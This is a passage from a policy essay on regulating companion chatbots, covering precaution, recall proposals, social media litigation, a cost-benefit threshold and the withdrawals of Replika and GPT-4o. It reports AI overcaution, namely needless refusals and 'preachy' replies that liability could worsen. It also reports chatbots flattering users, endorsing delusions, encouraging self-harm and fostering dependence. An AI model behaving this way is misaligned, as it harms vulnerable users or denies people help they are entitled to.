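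Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harm, as they do for polluted rivers. Consumer Reports describes a related idea, a "bad if true" list on which possible harms would move up, down or off as evidence came in. Like the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line, such reports couldn't show how often harm occurs. But a registry could collect the same information from everyone and keep contact details, so that researchers could check the accounts.

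### Collingridge's dilemma

Rules may also become harder to impose as a product spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

Chatbots fit this description fairly well. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a ban on chatbots claiming to be conscious would have upset hardly anybody, but few legislators would have seen a reason for one. Four years later the reason is clear, and some users have spent months talking to a chatbot they believe loves them.

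In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the American think tank Brookings, Bernstein (2026) relies heavily on this second half of the dilemma. She argues that while legislators wait, people form habits and attachments, and society comes to accept them as normal. Users of the companion chatbot Replika were greatly distressed when an update changed their companion's personality. Bernstein writes that "delay is not a neutral choice", because in the meantime all the users are in effect test subjects.

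The distress of Replika users does support her claim that change gets harder. It also means that a rule that suddenly removed a companion could hurt the people it was meant to protect, so a law passed late may need to phase in its changes.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough, and recommended choices that people could easily correct once they found a mistake. He did not conclude that governments should regulate strictly from the start. His advice applies to laws as well as technologies, because a broad ban can also become entrenched once politicians have defended it and companies have built systems to comply.

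### Two versions of precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under uncertainty, but its original texts differ on how far it goes. The most widely cited text is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

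This is a fairly cautious statement. The damage must be serious or irreversible, the measure must be worth its cost, and even then the principle removes only one excuse for delay. Governments wrote it about the environment, and it doesn't specify how likely the damage has to be.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, went further. It covers human health as well as the environment, and it calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if scientists haven't fully established the cause. It drops the condition about cost and shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry out the activity.

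JCOTS's approach is closer to the Rio Declaration. It wants to reduce extreme harms with measures such as crisis protocols, a constant notice that the chatbot isn't human and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. It also wants to collect data on the results. Bernstein's proposal is closer to the Wingspread Statement, because it would require companies to show that their products are safe.

### The Brookings proposal: approval and recalls

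Bernstein, a law professor, wants regulators to treat companion chatbots as a public health problem, much as they treat drugs and medical devices. She includes the companion features of general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. She describes three layers of harm. The first is a lack of safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm. The second is design that keeps people talking by making them emotionally dependent. The third is the loss of social skills, especially among children who never have to deal with a companion that is busy, bored or annoyed.

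American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would have them look instead at the software's actual effect on health. Before launching a companion chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot stays within safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

Bernstein considers recalls more urgent than approval, which would come too late for products already on the market. Companies carry out most recalls of cars and medical devices voluntarily, but she argues they do so because a regulator could force them. No American agency has that power over chatbots. She would create it, and would require companies to report harm and changes in how people use their products.

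A chatbot recall could be quick. Carmakers already fix some defects by sending new software to the car, under the road safety regulator's supervision, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature in the same way. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Under Bernstein's system, a regulator could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the update if it had refused.

She also answers some practical objections. If a company moved abroad, Apple and Google could remove its app from their American stores. She responds to the complaint that reporting would be a burden by saying that companies already collect the data for advertising and training. A refusal need not be final, since more than a third of new drug applications at first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

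Her argument for a level playing field is also convincing. A company that makes its chatbot less engaging risks losing users to one that doesn't, and the trial in which people preferred flattering replies suggests that the risk is real. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage.

Pre-market approval is harder to defend. To show that a chatbot doesn't displace children's friendships, a company might have to follow children for years, and by then it would have replaced the model. This is the same pacing problem that makes independent research obsolete. Requiring approval for every update would also delay safety improvements, including those that made GPT-5.4 less likely than GPT-4o to encourage delusions. Approval based on short, standard tests of a chatbot's replies would be more practical, but it would cover only the first layer of harm and part of the second.

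Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because a company can bring its product back after making it safe. But a car recall usually concerns a particular defect in a particular model. These bans would remove every product that simulates a human relationship, including any that nobody has shown to be dangerous. If a company that sells companionship had to remove it to comply, it would be selling a different product.

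A recall in the ordinary sense would need less justification. If a model repeatedly encouraged a simulated user's delusions, as Grok 4.1 Fast did in the tests with "Lee", a regulator could order the company to fix it without first proving that chatbots in general cause psychosis.

### What happened with social media

Supporters of early rules often point to social media as a warning. JCOTS draws three lessons from it: companies' voluntary commitments mostly failed, scientific evidence alone could not produce timely solutions, and a lack of public data delayed action. American states began passing laws specifically about social media only in the last three years, and Congress has passed none.

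In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that 29 states sued the company in 2023 and that their case went to trial in August 2026. A girl who was 13 in 2021 was about 18 by then, and too old for the protections the states later won.

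The harm caused by the delay depends on how harmful social media is, and researchers still disagree about that. A 2019 review cited by JCOTS examined more than 80 reviews and major studies and found a small negative link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being, based mostly on weak research. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of more recent studies, lists many dangers that young people meet online, including sexual blackmail and material that encourages eating disorders, but reports that firm conclusions about causes are still hard to draw. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) reports that scientific organisations have reached different conclusions and given governments different advice.

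After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* sets out the evidence as a lawyer might. It includes Meta's own research, in which large majorities of clinicians believed that social media worsens teenagers' anxiety and depression. That was a good reason to investigate, but clinicians mainly see teenagers who are already unwell, so their opinion can't show how social media affects other teenagers.

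Trials have a different weakness. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that they usually ask one person to quit social media while their friends stay on it. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may just miss the party invitations, whereas if her whole school quit, people might start arranging parties another way. Critics of social media worry mostly about its effect on the whole group, which such trials can't measure.

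JCOTS calls the slow response to social media a policy failure. That criticism is fair where children suffered serious, documented harm that companies could have prevented. For teenagers in general, the harm from the delay could be very large or quite small.

### What the courts decided

In 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and ordered them to pay $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

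New Mexico won two decisions against Meta. In March, a jury found thousands of violations, with penalties totaling $375 million (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He found that its platforms had created a public nuisance, partly by contributing to a mental health crisis among young people (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026).

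The judge's ruling best supports the claim of widespread harm, because it concerns young people across a state, whereas K.G.M.'s jury considered one person. But a finding that Meta contributed to a crisis doesn't establish how much it contributed. The ruling is also a poor example of acting before the harm is proven, because the court needed more evidence than a legislature does. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the court could order remedies only for harms the evidence showed to be continuing and for "highly probable risks of harm".

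The largest case ended in a settlement in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay the states at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The main changes for users under 18 include a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift, and an end to showing the number of likes (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). An independent auditor will check compliance. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

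The full $17.1 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Spread over ten years, it comes to less than 1% of that revenue a year. The prospect of paying years later may not be enough to make a company this large change a profitable design, which is an argument for setting rules in advance.

The condition about rivals also supports Bernstein. If TikTok and YouTube agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night-time block gets longer. Meta was evidently less willing to restrict its products that far while teenagers could switch to a competitor.

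*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes the settlements that followed. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. By early November, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was due to begin in Los Angeles. The trial was meant to be a test case for thousands of others, and the settlements left lawyers with less idea of what juries would decide.

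These settlements are very weak evidence on whether social media causes depression. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because a plaintiff will struggle to show that a particular feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because they fear an enormous verdict from an unsympathetic jury.

### Where the comparison breaks down

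Chatbots differ from social media in ways that matter for the argument from delay. Much of the harmful material on Instagram comes from other users, and a teenager's experience depends on what her friends do. With a chatbot, the company's own model writes the replies and the transcript records them, so investigators can learn much more about a single case, and the company can correct the fault directly.

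Useful trials should also be easier to run. Most of the feared effects of chatbots, such as delusions, arise in private conversation, so researchers can learn a lot by changing one person's chatbot and leaving everyone else's alone. This weakens the claim that science will be as slow this time, if companies let researchers run such trials.

Chatbots are also less entrenched than social networks in one respect. A teenager who leaves a social network loses contact with people who stay, but she can change chatbots without asking her friends to move. A lonely user who is attached to a particular character, or to a chatbot that remembers months of conversation, may find it just as hard to leave, but this attachment affects far fewer people than the pressure to be on the same app as their classmates.

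Lawmakers have moved faster, too. Sixteen American states had passed a chatbot law less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Some companies have improved their products without a law that clearly required it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. Lawsuits and the threat of regulation may have encouraged these improvements, so they don't prove companies can regulate themselves. Grok 4.20 did much worse than GPT-5.4 in the test based on real chats, which suggests a legal minimum would matter most for the companies that have done least.

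Social media is a convenient example for people who want early rules, because many now believe the warnings about it were right. But earlier generations were just as sure that comic books and video games would make children violent.

### How sure do lawmakers need to be?

Precaution needs some limit, or any frightening story would justify any rule. A simple calculation gives one. Act if:

p × L × e > C

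Here p is the probability that chatbots cause the harm. L is the amount of harm they would do, if so, while lawmakers waited for better evidence. The share of that harm that a rule would prevent is e, and C is what the rule would cost over the same period, including any help that users lose. The left side is the harm a rule can expect to prevent. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

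p > C ÷ (L × e)

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 units of harm, a rule would prevent 30% of it (e = 0.3), and the rule costs 6 units. The threshold is then 6 ÷ (100 × 0.3) = 0.2. Lawmakers should therefore act if they think there is more than a 20% chance that chatbots cause the harm, even if they think chatbots are probably harmless.

The table changes only the cost. The examples in the last column are guesses about which rules might fall where.

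| Cost of the rule (C) | Probability needed (p) | A rule that might cost this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | A constant notice that the chatbot isn't human |
| 1.5 | 5% | A crisis protocol |
| 6 | 20% | Limits on flattery and romantic talk unless the user turns them on |
| 15 | 50% | A ban on companion chatbots for under-18s |
| 36 | No probability is high enough | A ban on all chatbots for under-18s |

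A rule that imposes a small burden needs much less evidence than a ban, so someone can consistently support a crisis protocol and oppose a ban on the same facts. The rule in the last row would be justified only if the probability that chatbots cause the harm were at least 120%. Even certainty wouldn't be enough, because the rule's burdens would still outweigh its benefits.

Even a rule that imposes little burden has to prevent enough harm to justify it. The table assumes that every rule prevents 30% of the harm, which is unlikely. If a notice that the chatbot isn't human prevented only 1%, its threshold would rise from 1% to 30%. If the ban on companion chatbots prevented 60%, its threshold would fall from 50% to 25%, and the ban would then need less evidence than the notice. Allan Brooks knew he was talking to software, so a notice would probably not have helped him.

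A rule that lawmakers can't easily repeal needs stronger evidence. Suppose a rule costs 3 units a year and good evidence will arrive in two years. If chatbots turn out to be harmless and lawmakers repeal the rule, it will have cost 6 units, as in the first example. If it stays in force for another eight years, it wastes 24 more. That extra loss occurs only if chatbots are harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the test becomes:

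30p > 6 + 24(1 − p)

The threshold rises from 20% to about 56%. This assumes that if chatbots prove harmful, lawmakers would adopt the rule after two years anyway, so its later effects are the same whether or not they act now. An expiry date or a compulsory review can therefore justify a rule that would otherwise need much better evidence. JCOTS recommends a similar measure, a report after one year on the data the law has produced, but doesn't propose that the law lapse.

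The formula can mislead if p is defined too vaguely. A chatbot has very likely made at least one person worse, so p would be close to 1 if it meant only that. But p has to be the probability of harm as large as L, which is set at 100. If the likely harm is only a tenth as large, L is 10, and the rule that costs 6 units fails even if p is 1. People who argue about whether chatbots "cause harm" may disagree about L, the size of the harm.

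Nobody outside the companies can estimate L well. A law requiring them to report serious incidents and how often their chatbots give dangerous replies might prevent little harm by itself, and so score poorly in this calculation. But it would help lawmakers estimate p and L, and so decide whether a stricter rule was worth the burden.

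## What is the case for waiting, or for acting more narrowly?

Most opponents of early regulation argue that a handful of terrible stories have made the danger look bigger than anyone has shown it to be, and that hasty rules would hurt people too. Few claim that chatbots are harmless, and many would accept some narrow rules now.

### How a few stories can produce a law

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread through a society in an "availability cascade". Someone voices a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval,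 so the public hears less of the evidence against the fear.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. By 1953 a chemical company had filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste, and a school and more than 200 houses later went up around it. In 1978 local newspapers ran frightening stories about the site. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Residents screamed at the governor, who was seeking re-election, that he was killing their children. In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, which turned out to be flawed.

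The government moved hundreds of families away from Love Canal. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste across the country, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein say nobody had proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

The parallel with chatbots is clear. Few politicians want to tell a bereaved mother that her son's death proves little, and the press has retold the same few dozen cases many times. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately draw attention to a risk "availability entrepreneurs". The term would cover the lawyers and support groups behind many of the chatbot cases, but also a company that publicised cases of users its chatbot had saved.

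Vivid stories can also stop people from asking how likely a harm is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked people what they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from their drinking water. Their answers did not vary with the size of the risk, even when one risk was ten times another. If people react the same way to Adam Raine's story, they may demand the same law whether chatbots contribute to ten deaths a year or ten thousand. People also sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a substantial risk as if it didn't exist, as Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect*.

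But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they cite the struggle for black civil rights as one example.

Later evidence on Love Canal is mixed. New York State tracked more than 6,000 former residents and found that they were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects, according to Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*. However, *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found that women living there before the evacuation had an unusually high rate of premature births. Earlier blood samples had also shown higher levels of two chemicals in the people who lived closest to the canal. The residents' fears were probably exaggerated but had some basis.

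The theory therefore gives lawmakers a reason to check a popular fear rather than dismiss it. With chatbots, they can often do this by reading the transcript. Many newspapers printed ChatGPT's last messages to Zane Shamblin, but that coverage doesn't make the messages any less alarming.

### The charge of moral panic

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat, often about the effect of new entertainment on young people. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* applies the term to the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. It lists earlier suits in which families blamed a suicide on a song by Ozzy Osbourne, the music of Judas Priest, the online game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. These suits generally failed because American law protects such works as speech and the families struggled to show that the works had caused the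 deaths.

The article's best evidence is a longer excerpt from Setzer's chats. Many news reports quoted the chatbot's reply, "That's not a good reason to not go through with it", which sounds like encouragement. The same message also told him, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!", so anyone who saw only the first line would badly misjudge the exchange.

The comparison with music and television is less convincing. Osbourne's record played the same words to every listener, whereas a chatbot writes its replies for one person and can respond to what that person has just said. The article concedes that the chatbot failed to warn anyone about Setzer. It also states flatly that social media doesn't lead to poor mental health in young people, although researchers still disagree about that. Earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false, since some alarms, such as those about cigarettes,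 were correct.

Its most useful suggestion is that people decide in advance what findings would convince them that chatbots are or are not a problem. This would restrain both campaigners who treat every new death as proof and companies that can find a flaw in any study.

### Precaution can point both ways

In later work, including *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone. If lawmakers must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, they can neither regulate nor decline to regulate, because both carry risks. He thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

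Two cases from his article with Kuran show how this happens. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed 230 people, the American government tightened airport security against terrorists, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or missile. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the new measures may have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive, and some travellers would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. In 1989 a scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, led its maker to stop selling it in the United States. If apples became more expensive as a result, children may have eaten fewer of them, and the harm to their health could have outweighed any benefit.

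A restriction on chatbots could have similar hidden victims, such as a suicidal teenager who has confided only in a chatbot that must now end the conversation. A ban that covers carefully supervised chatbots could also deprive people of the kind of product that eased depression in the Therabot trial. Newspapers will rarely report these losses, because there is no record of the conversations people would have had.

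Sunstein's argument is much weaker against the cautious form of precaution in the Rio Declaration, under which a measure's benefits must justify its drawbacks. Opponents of regulation also need evidence for the harm they predict it would cause. Nobody knows how many people chatbots harm or how many people a restriction would harm, so uncertainty is not by itself a reason to wait. Both unknowns are a reason to prefer measures that take little away from users.

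### ITIF's narrower programme

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made one of the most detailed proposals for narrower regulation. In August 2026, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* acknowledged that recent suicides and shootings show "a clear need" for effective rules. ITIF supports protocols that refer suicidal children to crisis services, and a California requirement that companies report each year how many referrals they make. It also wants better parental controls, more research and clear standards for chatbots that offer therapy. A companion chatbot that plays a role such as teacher or nurse would have to report abuse, as people in those jobs must. ITIF opposes bans for minors, age checks for every user, compulsory time limits and broad duties to prevent harm.

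It objects to broad duties because nobody can tell in advance what they require. A company that could be sued over any conversation about suicide or eating disorders may refuse to discuss them at all, even with someone who wants to recover. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* made the same complaint about a North Carolina bill that would give companies a "duty of loyalty" to their users. The worry is realistic, since OpenAI admitted in January 2026 that ChatGPT still produced unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and lawsuits may already be pushing companies to be more cautious.

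Specific rules have gaps too, because legislators can't list every harmful message in advance. Legislators could reduce the incentive to refuse by protecting companies that pass published tests, if those tests penalised needless refusals as well as dangerous replies.

Age checks burden adults, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone's age. Users can easily lie about their birth date. Requiring an identity document works better, but it excludes adults who have none and ends anonymity for the rest. OpenAI estimates age from how people use their accounts, and adults it mistakes for children must take a selfie to prove their age. ITIF reports that one age-estimation service has a success rate of 99.3% with 13- to 17-year-olds, but that figure doesn't measure how often it mistakes adults for children. If such a system misjudged 1% of a billion adults, ten million people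 would have to take a selfie to use a chatbot normally.

ITIF would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and require apps and websites with age-restricted content to check for that mark. This protects adults' privacy much better, but it doesn't help children whose parents don't use it, and those children may be among the most vulnerable.

ITIF is least convincing on sycophancy, which it says legislators are scapegoating. It cites the experiments in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred flattering replies, to show that users enjoy affirming language. But in the same experiments, flattery also made people less willing to repair a relationship, so what users enjoy is a poor guide to what is good for them. ITIF's point about drafting is better. Under a law against "excessively sycophantic" replies, a company might not know whether politeness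 counts. A rule could avoid this by targeting something testers already measure, such as how often a chatbot endorses a delusion.

### The free-speech objection

ITIF argues that rules about harmful content also have a constitutional problem in the United States. If officials decide what a chatbot may say to a teenager, the government is probably violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If companies have to decide, they may remove lawful material to be safe. A ban for minors would also shut out adults who can't prove their age or don't want to reveal who they are.

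Users have an interest in what they can read, whoever or whatever wrote it. A gay teenager who can't safely talk to his parents loses something if a law makes chatbots avoid the subject of sexuality. That interest would remain even if a chatbot had no speech of its own to protect. Some people argue that it has none because it has no beliefs or intentions, and the Freethink article takes this argument seriously, although it is generally wary of limits on speech.

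Courts have only begun to decide how far this protection goes. The free-speech objection is strongest against laws that ban whole topics, and weaker against laws that require a crisis protocol or make companies publish how often their chatbots give dangerous replies, because those laws need not stop users from discussing anything. They do compel companies to speak, which American courts also examine. A successful free-speech challenge would settle what the government may do, but it would not show how much harm chatbots cause.

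### Doubts about reminders

A measure that seems to have little downside can still backfire. New York law requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and California has a similar rule for minors. Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee questioned these rules in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

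Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know they aren't talking to a human. This casts doubt on the rules' premise that reminding people what a chatbot is will make them less attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports Campos-Castillo's view that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell their classmates. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might make people more attached.

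Reminding users that their chatbot companion is not human might also hurt some of them. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo said that for users who feel they have nobody else, such reminders could increase the risk of suicidal thoughts, including a wish to "join" the chatbot in its own reality.

These doubts matter because a reminder seemed the least burdensome rule in the earlier calculation of how sure lawmakers need to be. If reminders make some isolated people feel worse, lawmakers need better evidence to require them than that small burden suggests. But the researchers haven't shown that reminders do this. They make a plausible argument from studies of attachment and call for research on when to send reminders and how to word them. A company could quickly test different versions by randomly assigning them to users.

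Reminders also make more sense for someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who apparently took "Big sis Billie" for a real woman, than for people who know they are talking to software. Banning chatbots from claiming to be human could have protected him without interrupting everyone else with reminders.

Campos-Castillo takes the danger seriously despite the lack of evidence. She told The State News (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026) that lawmakers should consider adults as well as teenagers, because adults can also become dependent when they lose their usual support, for example after leaving school or retiring.

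Researchers and campaigners who disagree about regulation often agree that research is needed. At an ITIF event in 2025, Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project called for "much, much more" research, according to Route Fifty's *‘More research needed’ on regulating human and AI relationships*. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, warned at the same event against regulating too early. He asked what would have happened if people had needed paperwork or an age check before plugging in an electrical appliance. His example supports narrow safety rules better than it supports having no rules. The United States had a national electrical code by 1897, when very few homes had electricity, and the code set standards for wiring while leaving people free to use their appliances.

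### When companies withdrew access

Three companies have already run rough versions of the experiment that critics fear by removing something users had become attached to, and one did so twice.

The first was Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that the reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

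De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and found more signs of mourning and worse mental health afterwards. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, reports that the rise in negative posts lasted for close to a month. The timing makes it hard to argue that these were unhappy people who would have written the same things anyway. But people who post about Replika probably care about it more than most users do, and a sad post doesn't establish that its writer has a mental health condition. The episode also shows that a restriction can spread well beyond its target, since the regulator was worried about Italian children and adults around the world lost a feature they had paid for.

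On 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, after capping their use at two hours a day. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes users' reactions to such limits. One wrote that many teenagers use these apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". Some users wanted stronger protection for minors but thought a sudden, total restriction would take away the support along with the sexual content. Another user said they had told a chatbot they were underage and it had continued with sexual language.

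That last account is a good reason for a company to act, but the ban may not have kept out everyone it was meant to protect. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes the site's age checks as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. A girl who claims to be 25 may be worse off than before, because the site will treat her as an adult.

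OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice, first in August 2025, when it replaced the model with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days of that protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote that it had "saved me from anxiety and depression". Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights. But the posts came from only 381 accounts and carried the hashtag #keep4o, so they can't show how ordinary users felt.

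OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of its 900 million weekly users at the time, the removal affected about 900,000 people. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found complaints about much more than access. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI had confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The company presented this as a safety measure, but someone confiding in GPT-4o could feel as though a stranger had taken over.

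### Grief or dependence?

This distress may mean that users lost something that was good for them, as a person does when a friend moves away. Or it may show that they had become unhealthily dependent, which would make it evidence of the harm that regulators want to prevent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to fight its retirement. GPT-4o's users fought to keep a model that endorsed delusions far more often than its successors.

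Distress at losing an AI companion doesn't by itself show that the companion was harmful, because people grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users described loneliness, symptoms of depression and something like bereavement. The researchers caution that existing evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion AI as a clinical disorder.

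It would help to know how these people were doing some months later. The loss was probably good for them, however much it hurt, if they were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends, but probably not if they were still lonely and had found nothing to replace the chatbot. The negative mood in the Replika posts faded weeks before the company restored the feature, so some users may have adjusted, but the unhappiest may have stopped posting.

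The practical advice for lawmakers is the same under both readings. Someone who has lost a comfort and someone who is dependent will both cope better with warning and a gradual change. Lai suggests that companies plan for the end of a model by letting users keep an archive, use the old version for a while or carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. A law could require this without letting a dangerous model stay online indefinitely, and could allow an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

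### How easily can lawmakers undo a mistake?

Kuran and Sunstein give reasons to doubt that a legislature can repeal a rule that proves useless, and the case for acting early depends partly on that assumption. Once a fear is widely accepted, anyone who questions a law based on it risks looking heartless and has little chance of changing it alone, so the law can outlast the evidence that inspired it. Congress added $12 billion to Superfund in 1986 and 1990, even though government scientists had reported in 1982 that the evacuated part of Love Canal was as habitable as comparison areas.

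This example shows that such a law can last, but not that such laws usually do. Superfund also pays to clean up many other sites, so doubts about Love Canal were never enough reason to repeal it. Kuran and Sunstein picked their cases to illustrate a theory, and in a footnote they "plead guilty" to exploiting their readers' reliance on vivid examples. Working out how often legislatures repeal or revise laws passed after tragedies would require a full list of such laws, including the forgotten ones.

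Bills often change before they pass. ITIF notes that an early version of the CHAT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have barred minors from companion chatbots unless a parent registered the account. The version introduced in July 2026 dropped that requirement. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned companion chatbots for under-18s. But stopping or softening a bill is much easier than repealing a law, because a repeal needs a new majority.

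An expiry date reverses this, since the law ends unless a majority votes to keep it. In 1994, after several mass shootings, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

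An expiry date therefore makes laws easier to end, but doesn't ensure that legislators will end the right ones. They can renew a bad law because they fear being blamed for the next death, or let a good one lapse because its supporters have lost an election. A chatbot law would have a better chance of a fair review if it required companies to supply data from the start and stated which results would justify keeping it. Without these requirements, legislators would probably decide on renewal much as they decided on the original law, by thinking of the most recent case.

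## What rules and safeguards have followed, and do they work?

American states have passed chatbot laws quickly, but few are old enough to have produced results. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count only laws on companion chatbots and find 12. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Neither count includes the stricter laws that California and New York enacted in September and October. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced this year in 37 states.

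The strictest rules cover only under-18s, partly because of a presidential order issued in December 2025. The order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. Allan Brooks, Zane Shamblin, Jonathan Gavalas and Stein-Erik Soelberg were all adults, so these rules would not have covered them.

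A law's exemptions matter as much as its rules. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's first chatbot law after the industry won exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Some exemptions are sensible, because people are unlikely to become emotionally attached to a shop's returns assistant. But a law that exempted ChatGPT would not cover most of the cases in the lawsuits.

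### Disclosure and break reminders

The lightest rules require chatbots to tell users that they are not human. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, requires it if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. Under the California law, when a company knows that a user is under 18, its chatbot must also remind that user every three hours to take a break.

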